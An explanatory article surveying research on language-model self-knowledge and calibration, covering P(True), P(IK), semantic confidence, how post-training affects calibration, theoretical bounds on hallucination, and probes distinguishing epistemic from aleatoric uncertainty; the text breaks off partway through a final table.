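Suppose a researcher tries to find where a model is uncertain by marking every word that people read slowly or fail to predict. In the sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace, a reader who doesn't know the answer can only guess at a city, while a model that has learned the fact can give "Tupelo" almost all of the probability. When a passage is shown a second time, people still miss many words that GPT-2 can copy. The researcher would mark the model as uncertain in both places, although it can predict the next word. Dates probably cause the same problem as names, since a reader who hasn't learned a date can rarely work it out from the sentence. A probe trained on these labels could score well by detecting names and numbers, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge.

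The labels could also be wrong in the other direction. Oh and Linzen note that people learn many things without reading about them, such as the colour of bananas, and leave open whether people have knowledge that models lack. If they do, a word could be easy for every reader and still be a guess for the model.

Human labels are also the same for every model. Llama 3 may have learned where Elvis was born while a Pythia model with 70 million parameters has not, but the label would be the same for both. Researchers have to test a particular model to find out whether it has learned a fact.

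## Testing whether models can tell which questions they will get right

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic began by studying calibration in language models. They also tested whether a model could identify which of its own answers were right and predict, before answering, which questions it would get right.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" studied base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came mostly from two large collections, BIG Bench and MMLU. The open questions, for which the model writes its own answer, covered trivia (TriviaQA), arithmetic, story completion (LAMBADA), Python programming and school maths problems (GSM8K). The models are long obsolete, but researchers still use versions of the tests.

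### Picking a letter

In the first test, the prompt gives a question and its possible answers, labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on. The model's probabilities for the letters serve as its probabilities for the answers. Kadavath and colleagues sorted the questions into ten equal groups by the probability of the model's preferred answer. They compared the average probability in each group with the share of questions the model got right. The average gap between the two is called the expected calibration error.

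The paper plots these errors on charts without giving exact values, and reports no AUROC for this test. The error fell as models got larger, and fell further when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest model was well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse and lowered accuracy. The 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability, and even 20 solved examples did not help. Ordinary options only require a model to work out which answer fits best, but using "none of the above" correctly also requires it to judge whether that answer is right.

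In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested whether the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to answers were calibrated, and concluded "a relatively emphatic no". The models' confidence was often close to 0 or 1 whether or not the answer was right. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave practically all its probability to respiration and none to photosynthesis.

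The results differ partly because the two groups scored answers differently. Jiang and colleagues also showed the model lettered options, but they used the probability of each answer's full text, which depends heavily on wording. In one case the right answer got a probability of 0.04 when worded as "devoted" and 0.94 when worded as "dedicated". Scoring the option's letter avoids this problem because a letter has no synonyms. Kadavath and colleagues found that their own models were also less well calibrated when they had to write out the answer.

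The 2020 models also belonged to an earlier generation, and calibration improves with size. One of them, UnifiedQA, was a version of T5 trained further on question answering, and such training can make a model overconfident. Jiang and colleagues corrected much of the error by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Dividing by 2, for example, turns odds of 99 to 1 into about 10 to 1, which lowers a confidence of 99% to 91%. No experiment has separated the effects of scoring, size and training, but the success of such a simple correction suggests that much of the problem was overconfidence.

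### Judging an answer it has already given

In the second test, the researchers sampled an answer from the model and put it into a new prompt. The prompt might give the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" and the proposed answer "James Monroe", then offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability the model gives to (A) is called P(True).

The largest model judged proposed answers well when they came from existing multiple-choice tests, although it was overconfident near 0 and 1. It had more trouble judging its own answers. Without solved examples, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Models of every size found it easier to judge answers from smaller models than from larger ones. This makes sense, because a model must give some probability to any wrong answer it produces.

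Twenty solved examples made P(True) reasonably well calibrated, but mostly did not improve how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question before asking about one of them did improve this separation. For the question about the third president, the five were Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson again and Washington. Five samples show which answers recur, which a single sample can't do. They also provide alternatives to compare, which makes the task more like the multiple-choice test. The benefit was smaller for programs and worked maths solutions, presumably because correct ones vary so much in wording.

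Kadavath and colleagues' charts show that AUROC and calibration generally improved with model size. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more accurate than answers overall, and the gap widened as models grew. On the hardest tasks, though, good calibration in the small models means little. They got almost every maths problem wrong, so they could look calibrated by giving every answer a probability near zero.

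P(True) is also mainly a test of knowledge about the world. A model that knows the third president was Jefferson can reject "Monroe" no matter who proposed it. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two models to predict which of Llama3-70B's answers to MMLU questions were right. Qwen2.5-72B, which knows more of the answers, reached an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama3-70B itself reached 0.788.

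### Predicting success before answering

The third test removes the proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model that turns its hidden state at the end of a question into a probability, called P(IK) for "I know". To get training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times labeled "known" and 10 times labeled "unknown". They trained the whole model along with the new output, so P(IK) does not reflect only what the model learned in pretraining.

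The labels measure how often the model succeeds, which isn't always the same as knowing. Owain Evans, another AI researcher, gave the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then applied it to other kinds of questions and compared the results with those of a second version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python together.

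| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration transferred less well than ranking did. The researchers also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Perfect prediction scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On arithmetic, the version trained on trivia scored 0.194 despite its excellent AUROC. On story completion, it scored 0.431, much worse than always answering 50%, because its probabilities were consistently far too low.

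The transfer to arithmetic may be the least informative, though it looks the most impressive. The problems ranged from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers, so a predictor could rank them well using only the length of the numbers and the operation.

P(IK) also changed with the information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On the maths problems, hints that led to the right answer raised P(IK) more than hints that led to a wrong one, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it. So P(IK) depends on more than the topic of the question. But these results don't show that it reflects what this particular model knows, because an article containing the answer makes the question easier for any reader.

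### Self-knowledge or general difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues worried mainly that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines difficulty relative to a population of solvers, so distinguishing difficulty from self-knowledge requires at least two models that know different things.

The researchers used two models, A and B, with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of it mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. On the trivia test, there were 650 questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

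| | Average P(IK) where only A was right | Average P(IK) where only B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions that only it answered correctly than to those that only the other model did, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. General difficulty can't fully explain this, because it would have led both models to give higher scores to the same set of questions. But the differences are small, given that one model got each question right and the other got it wrong.

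The comparison also doesn't rule out a third possibility, that each model learned its weak subjects from the record of its own right and wrong answers it was trained on. A might have learned from its record that it does badly on sport, for example, just as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers also trained A to predict B's successes and B to predict A's. At predicting A's successes, A scored an AUROC of 0.8633 and B scored 0.8631. At predicting B's, B scored 0.8717 and A scored 0.8460.

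Self-prediction had no advantage for A and an advantage of about 0.026 for B. B might be better at this kind of prediction in general, but averaging the two advantages cancels any such effect and leaves about 0.013 in favour of self-prediction. Together, the two experiments show that P(IK) learns something specific to the model, but that another model can learn most of what P(IK) learns.

### Repeating the test on newer models

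A very small network that sees only the question can often predict whether a larger model will answer it correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained a classifier on those numbers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets, although it had no access to Llama's hidden states and the encoder could hardly have known many of the answers.

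The highest score came from a dataset called ParaRel, where Llama got nearly everything right in some subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others. A probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89 there, only 0.06 more than the small encoder. When Seo and colleagues tested on subject areas that were not in the training data, the encoder fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70. Much of the original performance therefore came from recognising the subject, but the hidden states did add something. The probe's advantage on the new subject areas doesn't necessarily come from self-knowledge, since an 8-billion-parameter model also represents the question in much more detail than a tiny encoder does.

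A fairer comparison uses another model of similar size. Xiao and colleagues did this with a trained version of P(IK) on MMLU questions, again using Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B.

| | AUROC with Qwen as predictor | AUROC with Llama as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting Qwen's success | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Predicting Llama's success | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy. Llama predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, and Qwen predicted Llama's correctly 78.2% of the time. These figures are not very informative, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would do as well. The AUROCs are more useful. Qwen had an advantage of 0.031 at predicting itself and Llama had a disadvantage of 0.006, which average to about 0.013, the same as for the two Anthropic models. Two pairs of smaller models in the paper average 0.009 and 0.005.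 Each test used only about 3,500 questions, so differences this small could be noise. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little self-knowledge of this kind, and for practical purposes they are right.

Other research also suggests that accurate confidence comes mostly from a record of past performance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, gave models a searchable record of their earlier attempts at similar tasks, including the confidence they had stated and whether they had succeeded. This improved the models' confidence estimates. Another model's record usually worked almost as well, except where the two models made different mistakes.

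Self-knowledge should show up on questions where one model succeeds and another fails. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that models of similar size succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. On these questions, signs that predict one model's success also predict the other's, which could hide any private information a model has. The researchers trained some probes to predict a model's success from its own hidden states and others to predict it from a different model's, using hidden states computed from the question alone. They trained the probes on all kinds of questions, but also tested them separately on those where the two models' results differed.

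The main experiments used post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A model's own hidden states gave a consistent advantage on factual questions where the models' results differed, but not on the full test sets. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the advantage in AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.034 for Gemma, 0.018 for Llama, 0.015 for the smaller Qwen and 0.022 for the larger one, all statistically significant. There was no such advantage in maths, perhaps because the difficulty of a maths problem depends more on its structure than on which facts a particular model has learned.

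This is the best evidence so far that hidden states carry information about what one particular model knows. Both probes were trained on the same record of successes, so differences in how well a model does across subjects can't explain the gap between them. But even the better probes were of little use for predicting which of these questions a model would get right. The published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for the probe on Gemma's own hidden states and close to 0.5 for Llama's, averaged over layers.

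Models' own statements about which questions they can answer are even less informative. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 post-trained models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. When one model said yes and another said no, they checked whether the first did better. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the average score was 0.037 on general-knowledge questions, and the relationship disappeared for pairs of models with equal overall accuracy.

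On one set of maths problems, a relationship remained even between equally accurate models. It came mainly from pairs in which only one model had reasoning training. The reasoning-trained models often solved the problem while estimating whether they could, so their estimates reflected the result of an attempt.

Moran and Whiting also tested, in seven cases, whether a model's success was better predicted by its own confidence or by the average yes-or-no answer of all the models. The average did better in six. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.750 for the average and 0.622 for the model's own confidence. Averaging many judgments removes noise, so the average would probably do better even if each model had some self-knowledge. The comparison between pairs is better evidence about self-knowledge, although it covers only what models say and not what their hidden states contain.

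Another way to separate self-knowledge from difficulty is to change what a model knows and keep the questions the same. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models on new facts and asked them before and after the training whether they could answer a set of questions. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the AUROC of their yes-or-no judgments fell in six. It fell from 0.739 to 0.519 in Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.016 to 0.042 in the other five.

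In a separate experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on new facts seems to have damaged its yes-or-no judgments in general. Their AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458 on questions the model had trained on and from 0.688 to 0.519 on questions it had not. A model that could detect what it had just learned should have updated its judgments, but the damage could explain why this one didn't. The failure to update therefore doesn't show that the judgments measured only difficulty before the training.

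## Whether confidence in an answer's meaning matches accuracy

On a multiple-choice test, the probability a model gives to a letter can serve as its confidence in that answer. An open question has no such token because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among these wordings, so each may get only about a third even if the model always answers Paris. The first token's probability doesn't help much either, because "It" and "The" can begin wrong answers as well as right ones.

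### Counting meanings instead of wordings

A way around this is to ask the same question many times and count how often each meaning comes up. Suppose a model gives these ten answers:

| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | Paris |
| It's Paris | 2 | Paris |
| The capital of France is Paris | 2 | Paris |
| Rome | 1 | Rome |
| It's Rome | 1 | Rome |
| Berlin | 1 | Berlin |

Only 30% of the answers use the most common wording, but 70% mean Paris. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers with the most common meaning, here 70%. A model is calibrated on meaning if, when its semantic confidence is 70%, the most common meaning is right for 70% of the questions.

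Grouping the ten wordings by meaning lowers the entropy from 2.45 bits to 1.16 bits, so more than half of the original uncertainty came from the choice of phrasing rather than from geography. But grouping doesn't help with a request such as "name a French city", because its many right answers have different meanings.

Small samples also exaggerate confidence. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, one will usually appear more often by chance. The more common answer will make up 62% of ten samples on average, and 56% of fifty.

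### Two kinds of model and three styles of answer

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple sampled fifty answers per question from Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters. The open-ended questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (difficult factual questions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths). For the factual questions, they used another language model to group answers that meant the same thing, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as one answer.

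The researchers tested both base and post-trained models. Each prompt included five solved examples that showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for maths only, after reasoning step by step.

| | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Well calibrated | Well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained model | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on school maths, overconfident on competition maths |

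Across more than 650 tests, only base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated. The same base models were calibrated on maths problems when they had to answer at once, so maths itself did not cause the poor calibration.

The underconfidence of base models that reason step by step is less of a failing than it sounds, because reasoning makes their most common answer much more accurate than the agreement between samples suggests. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at each problem, and its mistakes are spread across many different wrong answers. Its semantic confidence is then 60%, but its most common answer is right on nearly every problem.

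Larger base models were no better calibrated than smaller ones when they answered directly, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, however, found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites another study that found no improvement between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters, but that study measured how errors build up as a model writes.

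### Why predicting tokens could calibrate meanings

Nobody trains a base model to be calibrated on meaning, so the result needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step argument, but they have fully proved only the first step.

Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer with the top meaning by 6/7 and the probability of every other answer by 4/3 would change the split between the two groups from 70–30 to 60–40. Answers within each group, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", would keep their relative probabilities. The expected loss on the split would fall from 1.004 bits to 0.971.

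In general, write $c$ for the semantic confidence on question $x$, and $z$ for a complete answer. The possible corrections are

$$p'(z\mid x)\;\propto\;p(z\mid x)\,\exp\big(\tau(c)\cdot\mathbf{1}[z\text{ has the top meaning}]\big)$$

where $\tau$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. In the example, $\tau(0.7)$ is about −0.44. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no choice of $\tau$ lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when such corrections have little to offer.

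The second step assumes that pretraining finds any correction that is easy for the network to learn. Related work has proved the weaker statement that training a slightly larger network to the lowest possible loss captures every correction a small network can represent. The assumption also fits a difference between language models and image classifiers, which are sometimes badly overconfident. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of classifiers care about the number of errors and often keep training after the held-out loss has started to rise.

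The last step concerns when the correction is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it can't simply scale down all the answers that mean Paris. It has to adjust its next-token probabilities along the way. Suppose the model has three possible first tokens:

| First token | Original probability | Chance that the answer will mean Paris | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 1 | 0.257 |
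| It | 0.60 | 2/3 | 0.610 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0 | 0.133 |

The correction makes "Paris" less likely and "Rome" more likely as the first token. The probability of "It" hardly changes because "It" can begin either answer, so the model makes the rest of the correction later, by lowering the chance of Paris after "It" from 67% to 56%. To make these corrections, the model needs the probability, at every point, that its answer will end up meaning Paris. Before the first token, that probability is 70%, which determines which correction applies.

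The researchers prove that a network with access to these probabilities could make the correction with a small extra calculation. They don't prove that a model will learn to do this in training, but they conjecture that it will whenever it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

This would explain the results for step-by-step reasoning. Before a model writes out a page of work on a maths problem, it usually can't predict its answer, so it lacks the figure it would need to correct its confidence.

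To test the conjecture, the researchers sampled from each of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, collecting fifty answers to each GSM8K problem in each of the three styles. They then trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the model's own final answers directly from the question. For step-by-step reasoning, the adapted model had to give the final answer without doing the reasoning. On 2,000 held-out problems, they measured how far the adapted model's predictions were from the original model's distribution of answers.

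The original models were well calibrated except where the adapted models predicted the answers poorly, which happened in the tests with step-by-step reasoning and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This supports the conjecture, but there were only fifteen combinations, all from one model family and one dataset, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers. Training extra weights also shows what a model can easily learn to predict, but doesn't necessarily show that the original network already computes it.

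Even if the conjecture is right, the model needs to know only what it will say, not what is true. Suppose that when asked which country Vänern is in, a model answers "Norway" in 70% of samples and the correct "Sweden" in 30%. An adapter that predicted those shares would get a perfect score. The model could also be perfectly calibrated, since calibration is averaged over many questions. The link to truth comes from the training text, which shows how often answers at each level of confidence are right. The argument doesn't require the model to tell which of its 70% answers are wrong. P(IK) was a more demanding test in this respect, because it had to predict success on each question.

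The explanation also holds only if the test questions resemble the training text. The researchers therefore expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, where popular misconceptions would make a model confidently wrong. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice version of that test, so the prediction needs to be tested with open-ended answers.

### How later training changes confidence

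Reinforcement learning removes the pressure towards calibration. Suppose the shares in the ten-answer example match each answer's chance of being right: 70% for Paris, 20% for Rome and 10% for Berlin. If the model keeps answering in those proportions, it will be right 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time, compared with 70% if it always answers "Paris". A reward for right answers therefore favours always giving the best guess, which raises semantic confidence to 100% while the accuracy of that guess stays at 70%.

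Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which kind of training harms calibration. The first was the base model. Developers made the second by training the base model on example responses, still using log loss, and made the third by training the second on pairs of better and worse responses with direct preference optimisation. The third version was badly calibrated, and the first two were better. The theory predicts this, since only the last stage stops using log loss.

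*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of the training from that of the chat template, the fixed format that marks text as the user's or the assistant's. The paper tests six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using the probabilities of the four answer letters. The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points.

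| | Base model | Instruction-tuned, no chat template | Instruction-tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Average of all six | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

On average, instruction tuning added 13.1 points of calibration error and the chat template another 2.7, but the effects varied widely between models, as the two in the table show. Accuracy rose slightly, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template, while the models' confidence became much less reliable. The experiment did not cover open answers, but the change was in the same direction as in the Apple results.

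The chat format matters more when someone asks the model how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, P(True) averaged 15.8 points higher, and the confidence that models stated as a percentage was 18.1 points higher. The researchers call this an "ownership bias", although they put all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the calibration error without retraining.

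Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, attribute part of the damage to the earlier stage, training on example responses. They start from an earlier theorem that sets an upper limit on calibration error for data unlike the training data. The limit is tighter when a network's internal features vary independently, and other studies have found that training on example responses makes features less diverse. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a looser limit allows more error without causing it. The theorem also relies on strong assumptions about how the features are distributed.

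Their remedy is label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the example's next token toward 1. With 10% smoothing, the target is a little over 0.9, and the remainder is spread evenly over the other tokens in the vocabulary. This reduced calibration error on MMLU with almost no effect on accuracy, although it helped the Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters much less than the one with 8 billion.

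Huang and colleagues find substantial harm to calibration from a training stage that did comparatively little harm in the Mistral comparison. The two results are compatible because log loss pushes a model towards calibration on the text it is training on, which at this stage consists of requests and model responses, but does not guarantee that the model will stay calibrated on exam questions. How well calibrated it remains probably depends on the training examples and on how long the training lasts. All of these experiments measure outputs, so they don't show whether post-training also removes information from the model's hidden states.

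### Why a calibrated base model must state some falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues argue that good calibration makes some falsehoods unavoidable in a base model, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn.

Suppose a question asks for the birthday of a person whose birthday never appeared in the training text. In other text, half the replies to such questions give the right date and half are "I don't know". A model that matches these proportions assigns 50% to "I don't know" and spreads the other 50% evenly over 365 dates. Its average loss is 5.3 bits, and about half of its replies are false. A second model assigns 99% to "I don't know". It gives a false date only about 1% of the time, but its loss is 7.6 bits because it assigns almost no probability to the dates that do appear. Pretraining therefore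 pushes a model toward the first distribution. The second model is also miscalibrated, since it outputs "I don't know" about twice as often as it appears among the replies in the text.

The overall rate of falsehoods depends on how often questions concern facts missing from the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often such facts will come up. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements in the training text concern people who appear only once, about 20% of further statements will concern people who have not appeared at all. The model may have memorised all 200 of those birthdays, but their number still indicates how often birthdays missing from the training text will come up.

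Write $N$ for the number of training examples, $s$ for the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and $E$ for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration at one threshold, which minimizing log loss pushes towards zero. With 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract only about 2 percentage points. If $s$ is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model must then give false answers at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, so the formula gives no useful lower bound. The researchers also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to $s$, so the bound can't be made much stronger.

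The theorem extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not allow for questions or for "I don't know". It has several conditions:

- The facts must be arbitrary, so that knowing some of them gives no clue to the others.
- Each fact must have a single wording.
- The questions must come up as often in use as they did in training.
- The training text must contain no errors. Dropping this condition would normally make matters worse.

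Country capitals are also fairly arbitrary, but models seldom get them wrong because every capital appears many times. The formula also gives poor forecasts for individual models. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tried to turn the earlier theorem's lower bound into an equation with fixed coefficients, but found that the coefficients varied considerably with model type, capacity and data.

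The theorem still allows for a language model that never states falsehoods. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would be one, though it would predict text poorly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, accept the consequence that well-behaved assistants "should be poorly calibrated" as predictors of text.

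They think falsehoods persist after post-training mainly because tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. In one experiment, they used a simple form of semantic confidence with two samples. Four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if they judged their answers inconsistent. This reduced the number of wrong answers, but also the number of right ones. A test that counted only right answers would therefore have given higher scores to the versions that made more errors. They propose telling the model in advance what the penalty for a wrong answer is.

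Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that if a model gives any probability above zero to statements that were not in its training data, it will very probably state falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These assumptions suit birthdays but not arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and get new sums right.

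The main objection is that an answer's probability should not be treated as the model's confidence in it. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) point out that someone trying to predict a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as accurately as possible should say "heads" every time. A model that gives the same answer in every sample may likewise be making its best guess. They argue that nobody should expect such a model's output probabilities to match its accuracy, and that calling the gap a calibration failure is "a category error". They would rather have the model state a probability as part of its answer.

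This is a good explanation of why post-trained models look overconfident, but stated probabilities are not yet a good substitute. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models for a percentage in the usual chat format, the calibration error averaged 61 points, compared with 29 for P(True). Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but think better training could fix this.

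The objection is weaker for base models. In most text, a quiz question is followed by the correct answer rather than somebody's guess, so log loss pushes a base model's probabilities towards its chance of being right. Always giving the best guess wouldn't eliminate falsehoods either. A model that gives its best guess at an unknown birthday is wrong about 364 times in 365, the same as a model that picks a date at random. Ten samples would reveal that the second model is guessing, because its dates would nearly all differ, but the first would repeat the same false date ten times.

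## Probes that separate missing knowledge from open-ended text

Semantic confidence works for questions, where an answer is right or wrong. But language models mostly predict ordinary prose, where the next word may be a fact, part of a name or one of several good ways to go on. Ahdritz and colleagues at Harvard tested whether a model's hidden states show, at each token, if the model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because more than one continuation would fit.

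### A larger model as the answer key

Training a probe requires labelled examples, but nobody knows the true next-token distribution for ordinary text, so the researchers used a much larger model's predictions as a stand-in. They ran LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, on the same text as LLaMA 30B or 65B. Where the small model's prediction was uncertain and the large model's was nearly certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic, since it was absent in a better-trained model. Where both predictions were about equally uncertain, they labelled the uncertainty "aleatoric-like".

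A blog post about the work illustrates the comparison with a Wikipedia passage on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. LLaMA 7B's leading candidates for the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born, were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert", while LLaMA 30B was much more certain. The two models also differed widely on technical terms and on parts of a quotation that the larger model seemed to recognise.

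The main experiment used only clear cases. The researchers selected tokens at which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. They labeled a token epistemic if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits, labeled it aleatoric-like if the large model's entropy was within 0.1 bits of the small model's, and discarded the rest. For example, if LLaMA 7B had an entropy of 2.4 bits, the large model's entropy had to be below 0.2 bits or between 2.3 and 2.5 bits.

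The text came from 71,586 Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. If the large model had memorised an article, it would predict every word with certainty, including words that could not be predicted from general knowledge. The small model's hidden states could hardly show which articles the large model had memorised.

### Ruling out easy cues

The two models' entropies tend to rise and fall together, so a probe could score well just by detecting the small model's entropy. Restricting the data to a one-bit band of entropy removes most of this correlation. A probe could also rely on the preceding token. Almost anything can follow a full stop, for example, so both models usually have high entropy there. The researchers discarded examples until each preceding token appeared about equally often in the two classes.

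They also compared the probe with simpler predictors: the small model's own entropy, its entropy after they had retrained its last layer to imitate the large model's predictions, and a probe on the input embedding, which represents the preceding token before the network has processed any context. With labels from LLaMA 65B, the embedding probe had an accuracy of 55% and an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. That confirms that the balancing worked, but it doesn't rule out cues that span several words, such as "was born in".

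### Results on Wikipedia and other text

A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, performed almost as well as a small neural network. The researchers trained it on Wikipedia and tested it on other kinds of text without further training. The table gives AUROCs.

| Predictor and test text | LLaMA 7B, labels from 30B | LLaMA 7B, labels from 65B | Pythia 1.4B, labels from 12B |
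|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Linear probe, question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Linear probe, code | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Linear probe, European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Model's own entropy, Wikipedia | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Entropy after retraining the last layer, Wikipedia | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

LLaMA's hidden states clearly contain information that its output entropy lacks. The evidence is weaker for Pythia, where retraining the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the model's own entropy and the probe.

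The result also held for a post-trained model. With labels from Llama 2 70B, a linear probe scored 0.90 on both the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, while the chat version's own entropy scored 0.49. Post-training can make a model's output probabilities much less reliable, but here it left the information in the hidden states largely intact.

These scores come from test sets without borderline cases. When the researchers included every token in the band and set the threshold at 1 bit of large-model entropy, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 85% to about 75% and its AUROC from 0.93 to 0.83. Probes did no better than chance on tokens close to the threshold.

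Ordinary text is harder still, because the large model is seldom much more certain than the small one. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes to predict the large model's entropy and flagged tokens where the prediction was below 1 bit. A small neural network found 14% of the tokens it should have flagged, and 70% of its flags were correct. A linear probe found only 2%. When the training was changed to favour these rare tokens, the neural network found 27% of them, but about half of its flags were wrong. They acknowledge that this is not good enough for a practical warning system.

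### Errors in the answer key

The larger model doesn't know everything either. When both models lack the same fact, both are unsure, and the label says "aleatoric-like" although the text has only one right continuation. The opposite error is also possible, because the larger model may have memorised a phrase that could easily have been worded differently. These invented figures show how the same entropies can arise in different ways:

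| Next word | Small model's entropy | Large model's entropy | Label | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
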